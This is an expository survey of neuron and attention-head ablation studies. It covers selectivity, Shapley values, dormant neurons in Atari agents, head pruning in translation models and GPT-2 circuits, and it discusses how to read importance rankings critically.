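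A recent experiment on radar images distinguishes more clearly between neurons that respond to a feature and neurons that affect the output. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied a model that reconstructs hidden parts of an image. They found 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, the grainy noise in radar pictures. When they ran the model on a noisy image but replaced these neurons' activations with those from the clean version, the reconstruction became slightly worse. Doing the same with another 64 neurons, chosen by a gradient-based attribution score, recovered 44.1% of the lost quality on scenes not used to choose them. In a parallel test, three random sets of 64 neurons from the same layer recovered between 0.2% and 5.1%. The attribution ranking therefore identified neurons that the model uses to reconstruct the scene,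 while the selectivity ranking did not.

### Memorising networks are easier to break

Morcos and colleagues also tested how a network's reliance on single neurons relates to its ability to generalise. They shuffled some or all of the training labels, so that a network could learn the shuffled ones only by memorising them, and then deleted increasingly large random sets of neurons. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost their training accuracy after fewer deletions than networks trained on true labels. Without shuffling, networks that generalised better were also more robust to deletion. Among 200 networks with the same architecture and the same CIFAR-10 data, the five that generalised best to new images withstood deletion better than the five that generalised worst. Across 192 networks with various training settings, robustness to deletion had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

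Their explanation is based on description length. A network that has learned the structure in its data has a shorter description than one that memorizes each label separately. It should therefore use less of its capacity, so a random deletion is less likely to remove something it uses. If this is right, a network with a short description relies on fewer neurons, which is roughly what the efficiency argument assumes.

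Redundancy would produce the same curves, however, because a network with spare copies of everything also survives random deletions. Morcos and colleagues raise this possibility for dropout, which switches off a random fraction of neurons at each training step. A memorising network can withstand dropout by copying information into just enough other neurons. Their digit networks trained on shuffled labels tolerated deletions up to the dropout fraction and deteriorated quickly beyond it. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, made networks more robust while making their filters less selective and more informative about several classes at once. This robustness seems to come more from sharing information among filters than from using few of them.

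### Large damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed that selectivity is a poor guide to overall damage, but argued that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They ablated single filters in AlexNet and ResNet18 and recorded the change in accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, one filter responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Such losses are hard to see in overall accuracy because a 23-point drop in one of 365 equally common classes lowers it by only 0.06 points.

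The bed filter was one of many that mattered to a particular class. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing a single filter reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the filters, and the largest drop was 50 points. Removing the five filters that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random filters made almost no difference.

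The worst result among 365 classes will look bad for almost any intervention, so these figures need a baseline. Zhou and colleagues created one by rotating the layer's activations at random, deleting one coordinate and rotating back, which removes a random mixture of filters instead of a single filter. Removing a single filter did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random mixture, which suggests that individual filters are specialised.

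Removing more selective filters also tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, replied that this correlation is significant but relatively weak, with an absolute value of about 0.22. Some highly selective filters were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar mixture, with some units mattering to most classes, some to particular classes and some not at all. An importance ranking therefore depends on which behaviour is measured, and a filter near the bottom of a ranking for overall accuracy can be near the top of one for recognising bedrooms.

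### How pooling layers reverses a correlation

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, offered another explanation for the weak or negative correlations. They trained small fully connected networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, and averaged each result over 35 or 50 training runs. They ranked neurons by mutual information with the class, or by a version of selectivity based on information theory, and removed them in order. When they ranked all the neurons of a digit network together, removing the least informative ones did more harm than removing random ones. Within a single layer, the reverse was usually true, and the informative neurons mattered more.

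Invented numbers for a network with three neurons in each of two layers show how both can be true:

| Neuron | Layer | Selectivity | Accuracy lost when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 0.3 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |

Within each layer, removing a more selective neuron always does more damage, so the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is 1. Across all six neurons, it is −0.54. The second layer's neurons are more selective because they are closer to the output, but their functions overlap, so removing one does little damage. The first layer's neurons are less selective, but everything in the second layer depends on them. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The difference between layers also distorts the results when neurons are removed in order of rank. Removing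 the three least selective neurons here deletes the entire first layer, so no information about the image can reach the second.

Amjad and colleagues conclude that such scores should not be compared across layers, and that the paradox reconciles their results with those of Morcos and colleagues. The paradox probably explains only part of the difference, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation within each layer, and found it negative in early layers and absent in later ones. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues found the within-layer relationship weak in networks trained that way. Morcos and colleagues also removed neurons one at a time, while Amjad and colleagues removed them cumulatively.

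The cumulative tests also show that, because of redundancy, far fewer neurons can be enough for classification than must be removed to destroy it. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 destroyed classification, and removing all the others had a negligible effect, so the 70 were both necessary and sufficient within that layer. In the fourth hidden layer, about 250 top-ranked neurons had to be removed to destroy classification, although 100 of them were enough for full performance. Neurons can also matter only in combination. If the class depends on whether exactly one of two neurons is active, each neuron alone may carry no information about the class and score zero, although the pair determines it completely.

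Redundancy can hide the role of much larger parts as well. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) examined image classifiers containing Mamba blocks, which adjust their processing to the input. Freezing this adjustment in one block of a small model lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 percentage points. Freezing it in all the Mamba blocks at once caused a fifth to a third of the accuracy loss that came from disabling those blocks completely.

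### Training against selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that ablating neurons in trained networks could not settle the dispute. Ablation measures the effect of removing a neuron from a network that learned to work with it. It cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons, or whether more of them would help.

They therefore controlled selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss:

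$$L_{\text{total}} = L - \alpha\,\overline{SI},$$

where $\overline{SI}$ is the mean selectivity of the filters, averaged first within layers and then across them. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ promotes it. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective in a classification task, and trained 20 networks for each setting.

In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, cutting mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Cutting it to 0.12 returned accuracy to about its original level, and accuracy fell once selectivity went below 0.10. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2%. Promoting selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, and the strongest setting for ResNet18 reduced it to about 25%.

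The penalty might just move selectivity from single filters to combinations of filters. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved into combinations.

The timing of the penalty may matter. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) followed ResNet-50 networks through training on the full ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first pass through the data and then fell over the next few passes, except in the last group of layers. Suppressing selectivity from the start significantly reduced final accuracy, but suppressing it from the fifth pass onward made little difference. The paper describes the selective neurons that remain in the early and intermediate layers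 as vestigial, left over from when the network needed them. Throughout training, removing selective neurons from the last group of layers did more damage than removing random ones there.

The finding that early suppression hurts conflicts with Leavitt and Morcos's results, perhaps because the network and dataset were larger. It also weakens the inference from structure to efficiency, because a prominent feature of a trained network may be left over from training and no longer useful.

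### Neuron Shapley

Selectivity fails as an importance score partly because it doesn't take the network's output into account. The Shapley value does take it into account, and also allows for redundancy. Ghorbani and Zou estimated it for the filters of Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, by removing filters one at a time in many random orders and averaging the accuracy lost when each was removed. Two shortcuts made this feasible for 17,216 filters. They stopped each round of removals once accuracy fell below a set threshold, and counted the remaining filters' contributions as zero for that round. They also kept a confidence interval for each filter, and continued sampling only the filters that might or might not belong in the top 100.

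This sampling method treats the problem as a multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler decides which slot machines to keep playing. In SqueezeNet, a smaller network, it cut the number of samples per filter from about 100,000 to under 10,000 in most cases, and stopping early saved roughly another factor of ten. The method is designed to identify the top filters, so its estimates for the rest are less precise. Even so, its ranking of SqueezeNet's filters correlated at 0.988 with the ranking from the slower method.

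Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and used the other half for testing. Accuracy fell from 74% to 38% without the top 10 filters and to 8% without the top 20. With 30 removed, or 0.17% of all filters, the network did no better than guessing. They also ranked filters by conductance, a gradient-based score. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) defines it as the amount of the attribution from input to output that flows through a hidden unit. When filters were removed in order of conductance, it took about twice as many to lower accuracy by the same amount.

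Removing 20 random filters did no harm, but this is a weak control for removing the top 20. The top filters were more often in the early layers, where Morcos and colleagues found that ablations did more damage in all three of their networks. Twenty filters drawn at random from the whole network will mostly come from later layers. A matched control would draw random filters from the same layers as the top 20, and would show how much of the damage came from the particular filters and how much from their layers.

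The important filters also changed with the behaviour being scored. Ghorbani and Zou ranked filters by how much they contributed to the success of adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image cause a wrong answer. This ranking had a correlation of 0.3 with the ranking for ordinary accuracy. Removing the top 16 filters in this adversarial ranking cut the original attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on normal images fell from 74% to 67%.

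### A compact solution or a fragile one?

The 30 filters are a necessary set for Inception-v3's accuracy, at least when their outputs are replaced by means. A compact solution would also require a small set that is sufficient for that accuracy, and removing the top filters does not test for one. A network can depend on a few filters because they perform most of the computation, or because thousands of others need their output.

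Ghorbani and Zou's experiments on SqueezeNet provide some evidence on whether a small set of filters is enough to preserve a network's performance. They trained a version with dropout to recognise gender in photographs of faces, and it reached 95% accuracy, compared with 98% for the version without dropout. It tolerated the removal of almost half of its 2,976 filters when the lowest-ranked were removed first, but removing only the 30 highest-ranked still destroyed its performance. Losing about 1% of its filters could therefore break the network, while the smallest set shown to preserve its performance contained more than half of them. A smaller sufficient set may exist, since removing filters in order of rank is not an exhaustive search.

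Dropout made this SqueezeNet more robust to losing its top filters and also moved its Shapley values closer to zero. A network with many near-zero scores can therefore be more redundant, and the scores do not show that the low-scoring filters are idle. The small digit classifiers that Dixit and colleagues trained with a penalty on weight size are better evidence of compactness, because their top 40 neurons were both necessary and sufficient. The 70 active neurons in Amjad and colleagues' third layer were also necessary and sufficient, but only within that layer.

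Tests that remove units at random, like the one Morcos and colleagues used, can also miss fragility to targeted removal. Inception-v3 would look robust if judged by random removals alone. Some language models also collapse when researchers remove a few well-chosen units. In both cases, the size of the collapse is weak evidence of how many other units the model needs.

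## Networks that play Atari games

When a network relies on few units, it may have learned an efficient solution, or training may have left most of its units unable to work. Networks that learn to play Atari games provide evidence for both explanations. These games are a standard test in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a score. One of these networks is small enough that researchers have removed its parts in tens of thousands of combinations.

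### Removing every part of a 19-neuron network

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a network that plays Space Invaders, a game in which the player shoots at descending aliens. An evolutionary algorithm produced the network by repeatedly mutating and recombining the best-scoring networks, and was slightly more likely to remove connections than to add them. The final network had 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve neurons received a compressed description of two frames of the game, and six represented the possible actions. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human player. Shuffling its connection weights reduced the score to 129.

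Fakhar and Hilgetag first removed every neuron and every connection, one at a time, by setting the relevant connections to zero. They then removed parts in a sample of about 70,000 combinations and estimated Shapley values from the scores.

Removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections had little effect on the score, but removing just one of those connections, from the neuron to itself, did more damage than removing any other single part. A ranking of neurons would therefore place neuron 0 low, even though its self-connection would come first in a ranking of connections.

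The joint removals showed why. Neuron 0 represents taking no action. Input neuron −4 excites it, and its self-connection inhibits it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 overrides the other actions and the player freezes. Removing the connection from −4 as well restores the score, and removing only that connection does no harm. The connection from −4 therefore seemed unimportant in single removals, but its Shapley value was large and negative because it lowered the score whenever the self-connection was missing.

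To find such pairs, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated an interaction score for every two connections $i$ and $j$:

$$I_{ij} = \phi_{(ij)} - \phi_{i \mid \bar{j}} - \phi_{j \mid \bar{i}} .$$

Here $\phi_{(ij)}$ is the Shapley value of the two connections treated as one unit, and $\phi_{i \mid \bar{j}}$ is the value of $i$ when $j$ is absent. A positive score means the two connections contribute more together than separately, and a negative score means their contributions overlap. The self-connection and the connection from −4 had the highest score of any pair.

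The self-connection's importance is a sign of waste, because the connection mainly cancels a harmful input. The network would presumably play about as well if both connections were removed. Fakhar and Hilgetag call the arrangement costly and sub-optimal. It resembles the large but cancelled activation in the earlier four-unit example.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also recorded how much each single removal changed the correlations between neurons' activities. This measure agreed with the ranking from single removals but was unrelated to the Shapley values, so agreement between two measures did not mean the ranking was right. The mechanism above doesn't fully explain why the Shapley values ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons, since removing that neuron cuts both connections at once. The study covers only one network, the best of 32 that the algorithm produced, so it cannot show how common such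 pairs are.

### Dormant neurons

Larger game-playing networks often finish training with many neurons that hardly respond to anything. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, scored neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$, which has $H^\ell$ neurons, by its average activation relative to the rest of the layer:

$$s_i^\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i^\ell(x)|}{\frac{1}{H^\ell}\sum_{k=1}^{H^\ell}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k^\ell(x)|} .$$

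A neuron is $\tau$-dormant if its score is at most $\tau$. A score of 1 is average for the layer, so with $\tau = 0.1$ a dormant neuron has at most a tenth of the average activation. With $\tau = 0$, the setting for most of the paper's analysis, a dormant neuron has zero activation on all the sampled inputs.

In DQN, a widely used agent that estimates the value of each possible action, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training. Sokar and colleagues traced this mainly to moving targets, which arise because the agent learns partly from its own changing estimates of future reward. When they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the number of dormant neurons fell if the labels stayed fixed but rose if the labels were reshuffled every 20 passes through the data, with a jump at each reshuffle. Dormancy also grew in agents trained on a fixed set of recorded games, but fell when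 the targets were fixed as well.

A neuron with a low score may still be important, because the score measures activity. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) trained a network to continue a chaotic sequence of numbers and found a neuron whose activity barely fluctuated but whose Shapley contribution to the output was large. However, when Sokar and colleagues removed the dormant neurons during training, the agents played as well as before. Taken alone, this result might suggest that the networks were efficient, since the remaining neurons were enough for the task.

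Other tests suggested that the agents had lost capacity. Sokar and colleagues trained a DQN network with many dormant neurons to imitate a better agent. Its performance deteriorated, while a new network with random weights kept improving. They also tried recycling, which gives each dormant neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output hardly changes at first. Across 17 Atari games, this reduced dormancy and improved scores, especially when the agent made many weight updates for each step of play. Recycling random neurons, or the most active ones, made performance collapse.

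The last comparison shows that dormant neurons are safe to replace, but not that they caused the difficulty in learning. The imitation test doesn't show that either, because a trained network differs from a new one in more than its dormant neurons. Recycling is better evidence, although it also supplies fresh weights. It brought no gain in several simulated robot tasks. Sokar and colleagues attribute this to the networks having spare capacity, so dormancy may do little harm until an agent needs the dormant neurons.

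Later work has kept the idea that networks lose capacity but questioned whether neuron activity is the right way to measure it. *SingularClip* (2026) describes dormant neurons as one of several causes of a network's declining ability to learn. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, found that in a newer type of agent, recycling neurons based on their activity reset many that could still learn and missed others that could not. They replaced activations with gradients in the formula, since a neuron without a gradient cannot change. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) also reports better results from a different criterion in agents that learn in groups.

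### Sparse agents with frozen random features

Inactive neurons have also been interpreted as a sign of efficiency. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained agents whose first three layers, the encoder, kept their random starting weights. The encoder turns four successive frames into 3,136 numbers, which feed a trained layer of 64 neurons. Norton counted a neuron in that layer as active if its average activation exceeded 0.01. In Pong, 1 to 11 neurons were active, compared with 58 to 64 when the encoder was also trained. Agents with frozen encoders had 17 to 26 active neurons in Breakout and 42 in Space Invaders.

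Norton concluded that the number of active neurons reflects a game's complexity. Pong depends on about five quantities, such as the positions of the ball and paddles, so an agent should need few neurons to play it. Two agents each had 128 neurons in that layer, but 5 were active in one and 14 in the other, so the count was not a fixed share of the layer.

Norton set all the active neurons to zero to test whether the agents relied on them. Scores in Pong run from −21, a total defeat, to +21. The table gives results for six agents trained the same way except for the encoder.

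| Encoder | Active neurons (of 64) | Score | Score without the active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5 | +14.1 | −21.0 |
| Frozen | 7 | +18.4 | −21.0 |
| Frozen | 11 | +18.7 | −21.0 |
| Trained | 64 | +14.4 | −21.0 |
| Trained | 64 | +20.5 | −21.0 |
| Trained | 64 | +20.6 | −21.0 |

The last column provides little evidence about sparsity. When all 64 neurons are active, removing them deletes the whole layer, so no information about the screen can reach the rest of the network. The same is largely true of the frozen agents, because the neurons left in place are nearly inactive by definition. Norton also reports that removal gave a score of −21 after only 5 million training steps, before the agents could play, and interprets this as evidence that the dependence forms early. But two of the three frozen agents scored −21 at that point with every neuron in place, so removal could not have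 lowered their scores.

Silencing the inactive neurons was a more useful test. In an agent with three active neurons, this lowered the score only from +15.2 to +14.8, so those three were sufficient within their layer. The agent was less sparse elsewhere. In the next layer, 46 of the 64 neurons were active, and the encoder still had to compute all 3,136 features. A fairer comparison with the trained agents would remove 5, 7 or 11 of their neurons at random, to test whether they can also play with a small part of the layer missing.

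Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across lanes of traffic, shows why a count of active neurons needs a removal test. An agent can reach about 65% of the best possible score by pressing "up" on every frame, without using the screen input. Four of the six frozen agents did not depend on their active neurons. One had four active neurons and scored 22.0 with them and 21.9 without them. Another had none and still scored 21.1, because constant terms in the network made it press "up".

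The other two agents scored zero after Norton removed their active neurons, and Norton counts them as genuine bottlenecks. But before the removal they had scored only 20.8 and 21.2, no better than agents that always press "up". Their active neurons may have done little more than add a constant bias towards that action. If so, the agents needed these neurons to score, but the neurons carried no useful information about the traffic. Setting each neuron to its average activity, instead of to zero, would help to show whether this was the case.

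Norton acknowledges that three frozen agents, with 5, 7 and 11 active neurons, are too few to establish a relationship between the number of active neurons and the score. The sample is also selective, because only these three of about 20 random encoders passed an early screening test. All five Pong agents with one or two active neurons lost on average, with scores from −0.9 to −11.5. Among trained agents, the number of active neurons did not distinguish good agents from poor ones, although the better ones had a lower participation ratio in the next layer's activity.

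### Subtracting the average screen

A follow-up study led Norton to withdraw the conclusion about complexity. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, proposed that neurons die when their inputs lie far from zero compared with how much they vary. If $z$ is the list of numbers from the encoder, this ratio, called the offset, is

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[z] \rVert}{\sqrt{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(z_j)}} .$$

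When the offset is large, every screen produces nearly the same inputs, so a neuron with random weights tends to be either always on or always off (with an output of zero). If it is always off, it has no gradient, and ordinary training cannot turn it back on. Most of a Pong screen is a bright, unchanging background, and the median offset after a random encoder was 27.5 in Pong, compared with 2.9 in Breakout and 1.3 in Space Invaders. The games' ranking by number of active neurons could therefore reflect their backgrounds instead of their complexity.

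Norton tested this by subtracting the average screen from every frame before it entered the encoder. With the same six random encoders, the number of live neurons in Pong rose from 3–6 to 59–63, counting a neuron as live if it switches on for at least 1% of screens. By the first study's stricter rule, 38–53 were live after the subtraction, still far more than before.

The agents also learned much faster. On ordinary screens, none reached a training score of 18 within 50 million steps. With the average subtracted, all of them reached it within 5 million, about as fast as agents with a trained encoder on ordinary screens. Shifting the encoder's output by a fixed list of numbers, without altering the screens, also changed the number of live neurons in the expected direction. Both changes affected the overall size of the inputs as well as their offset, so the experiment does not fully separate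 the effects of size and offset. Most comparisons used only one run per encoder.

The number of dead neurons is not a reliable measure of damage either. In Breakout, subtracting the average screen raised the number of live neurons but did not clearly improve scores, and agents with a trained encoder stayed about 200 points ahead. Reducing the learning rate of the 64-neuron layer kept 36 to 46 neurons alive instead of 9 to 26, but scores fell, perhaps because the lower rate slowed learning. In small image classifiers, raising the offset cut the median number of live neurons from 58 to 19 of 64, while accuracy rose from 92.8% to 96.4%.

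The frozen agents' sparsity is best explained by how they were constrained. Norton found that a trained encoder lowers its offset early in training, which a frozen encoder cannot do. Dixit and colleagues found that another constraint, a penalty on weight size, can produce sparsity in digit classifiers. In Pong, a few neurons were enough for good play, but agents learned at least ten times faster when most of the layer stayed active.

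## Attention heads in translation models and GPT-2

Transformers have far fewer attention heads than neurons, so ablating every head in turn is feasible. The resulting rankings are often very sparse, with a few heads that matter and many that seem to do nothing. Yet removing the seemingly useless heads together can seriously harm the model's performance, because heads overlap in what they do and later heads can change their output when an earlier one is removed.

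### Pruning heads in translation models

In 2019, two groups tested how many attention heads a translation model needs. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, studied an English-to-French transformer. The model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. It uses attention within the encoder, within the decoder, and from the decoder to the encoder. Each of these three kinds of attention has 96 heads, with 16 in each of six layers.

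Michel and colleagues first set each of the encoder's 96 heads to zero, one at a time. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. The intact model scored 36.05. Only eight of the removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and four of the eight raised it. The largest drop from removing a single head was 0.53 points.

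They then kept only the best head in a layer and zeroed the other 15. One head was enough in most layers, but in the last layer of decoder-to-encoder attention the score fell by more than 13.5 points. They had chosen the best of the 16 heads on the test data, which makes one head look more adequate than it is. When they chose it on separate data, keeping only that head significantly lowered the score in half of the translation model's layers.

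To remove heads from all layers at once, they needed a ranking. They multiplied each head's output by a switch $\xi_h$, normally set to 1, and scored the head by how steeply the loss changes with its switch:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| .$$

This equals the activation-times-gradient score, applied to a whole head. They removed a tenth of the heads at a time, lowest scores first, without retraining. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads without noticeable harm. BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, could lose about 40%. Performance dropped sharply beyond those points.

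Removing any one of 88 of the 96 encoder heads made no significant difference, but only about a fifth of the whole model's heads could be removed together. The comparison is not exact, because the joint test covered all three kinds of attention, and the decoder-to-encoder heads were the most sensitive. When Michel and colleagues pruned only the encoder's heads, the model still scored around 30 with a fifth of them left. Translations at that score are usable, but the six-point drop is more than ten times the largest loss from removing any single head.

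The gradient score also gave a better pruning order than the measured effect of removing each head. This may be because most of the measured effects were about a tenth of a BLEU point, which is hard to distinguish from noise. In a smaller German-to-English model, the ranking developed during training. After one or two passes through the data, all heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass onward, the model kept 85–90% of its BLEU score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

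In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues removed far more heads but let the model adapt. They scored the 48 encoder heads in their English-to-Russian model by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output back through the layers, dividing it at each step among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. In each layer, a few heads scored much higher than the rest. Many of these had recognisable roles, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its subject. One head in the first layer attended mostly to the rarest words in the sentence.

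To find out whether the model needed the other heads, Voita and colleagues gave each head a gate $g_i$ and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0) .$$

The gates opened and closed at random during this training, but each one eventually stayed almost always open or almost always closed. A larger $\lambda$ closed more of them. With the decoder's weights fixed and the encoder's free to change, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the model's BLEU score by 0.15. On film subtitles, a simpler task, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25. The heads with recognisable roles were removed last.

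These ten heads were sufficient only after retraining, which changed what they did. As other heads were removed, some of the remaining heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations. The result therefore shows how few heads the model could learn to use, whereas Michel and colleagues measured how many it was already using.

Voita and colleagues also pruned all three kinds of attention, then trained the same small layouts from new random weights. The smallest layout on their main dataset had 26 heads instead of 144. It scored 28.9 after pruning and 28.4 when trained from scratch, compared with 29.6 for the full model. Keeping the large model's weights improved the score by no more than half a point at any size. Most of the full model's heads were therefore unnecessary even for learning the task, and pruning again produced the more efficient network,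 measured in heads.

### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Code meant to remove a single head can easily remove something else because of a programming mistake. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake while auditing an existing program for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads.

Each head in a layer produces a list of 64 numbers, $z_h$. The layer joins the 12 lists end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix $W_O$, the output projection, before adding it to the shared channel. If $W_O^{(h)}$ is the part of the matrix that multiplies head $h$, the layer's output is

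$$y = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} z_h .$$

Setting $z_h$ to zero before the multiplication removes only head $h$. The faulty program instead zeroed 64 entries of $y$. Every entry of $y$ mixes the outputs of all 12 heads, so this removed part of every head's output.

A layer with two heads that produce one number each shows the difference. Let $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 2$, and let the output be $y = (z_1 + z_2,\; z_1 - z_2) = (3, -1)$. Removing the first head changes the output to $(2, -2)$. Zeroing the first entry of $y$ instead gives $(0, -1)$, which is not the result of removing either head.

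Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. The model reads four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and must supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the faulty scores correlated at 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap in the top five. A faulty ranking of this kind still has a top five, so the error can't be detected from the ranking's shape. Huang found the error in one program, so it is unknown how many published rankings it affects.

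### Five heads and their controls

Using the correct method, Huang then tested whether the top heads matter for copying. Huang measured the drop in the log-probability of the right word, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Accuracy was a poor measure because the intact model got 99.5% of the examples right, and an ablation can make it much less confident without changing its answer. Huang used half of the 200 examples to choose the five heads with the largest effects and the other half to test them.

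| Heads | Average effect of removing one head (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of 1,000 draws) |
| Five random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of 1,000 draws) |

A drop of 0.412 nats multiplies the probability of the right word by about 0.66. None of the 1,000 random draws of either kind did as much damage (p = 0.001). The control from the same layers matters because four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers.

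Still, this test is fairly easy to pass. The ranking of all 144 heads barely changed between the two halves of the data (a rank correlation of 0.974), and the top five heads in a stable ranking will nearly always beat random heads. The figure of 0.412 is also an average of five separate ablations. Huang did not remove the five heads together, so the experiment does not show whether the five together are necessary for copying.

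In a harder test, Huang checked whether the five heads matter specifically for copying. He repeated the ablations on simple additions and subtracted their effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, which implies that the ablations also raised the loss on addition by about 0.27 nats. About 8% of random sets of heads had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). In a larger, preplanned run with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, however, the selected heads passed this test (p = 0.001).

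Addition is an awkward comparison because GPT-2 small got every sum wrong, so the log-probabilities for addition measure its behavior on a task it cannot do. Huang also used only zero ablation, so some of the damage may be what Li and Janson call spoofing. The experiment supports the claim that each of these five heads affects copying more than other heads do, but it does not show that they are copying heads.

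### A circuit with backup heads

Even a correct ablation can make a head look less important than it is. In a classifier that detects prompt injection (text written to hijack a language model), Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) found that a few heads dominated the contributions. But removing the top six lowered the F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, by at most 0.015 from about 0.91. The researchers suspect that other parts of the network compensate. The best-studied example of such compensation is in GPT-2 small.

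In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, Mary. They measured performance by the difference between the two names' logits, the scores a model gives to tokens before converting them to probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was higher by an average of 3.56.

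Their proposed circuit has 26 heads, and its main path works in three steps:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that John has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to turn later heads' attention away from John. (The S stands for subject.)
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output.

Two further groups help with the first step. The last two groups are negative name movers and backup name movers. Negative name movers attend to the right name but lower its score, which reduces the margin. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong. Backup name movers contribute little while the name movers are intact, and start copying the name when an ablation removes the name movers.

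Wang and colleagues removed heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This preserved the information that a name belongs in a certain position but removed the information about which name was repeated. They found a similar contrast between single and joint removal in the MLP blocks. The model still performed well when they knocked out any one block after the first, but it could not do the task when they knocked out all of them.

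### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found compensation in a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, on prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport someone plays. It compared two measures of a layer's importance. The first applies the model's final step, which turns the shared channel into logits, to one layer's output alone, giving that layer's direct contribution to the answer. The second is the fall in the answer's logit when researchers ablate the layer.

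If $D_i$ is the direct contribution of layer $i$, and $\Delta_j$ is the rise in a later layer's contribution when layer $i$ is missing, then

$$\text{ablation effect}_i = D_i - \sum_{j\,>\,i} \Delta_j ,$$

provided the final rescaling of the channel stays fixed. One would expect ablation to do at least as much damage as the loss of the direct contribution, since later layers may also need the missing output. McGrath and colleagues found the opposite for most layers and prompts. Outside the late layers, the two measures were only weakly correlated.

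In their examples, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, although the compensation was only partial. They also found that some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less when an ablation had already weakened that answer. The model was trained without dropout, so none of its parts had been disabled during training.

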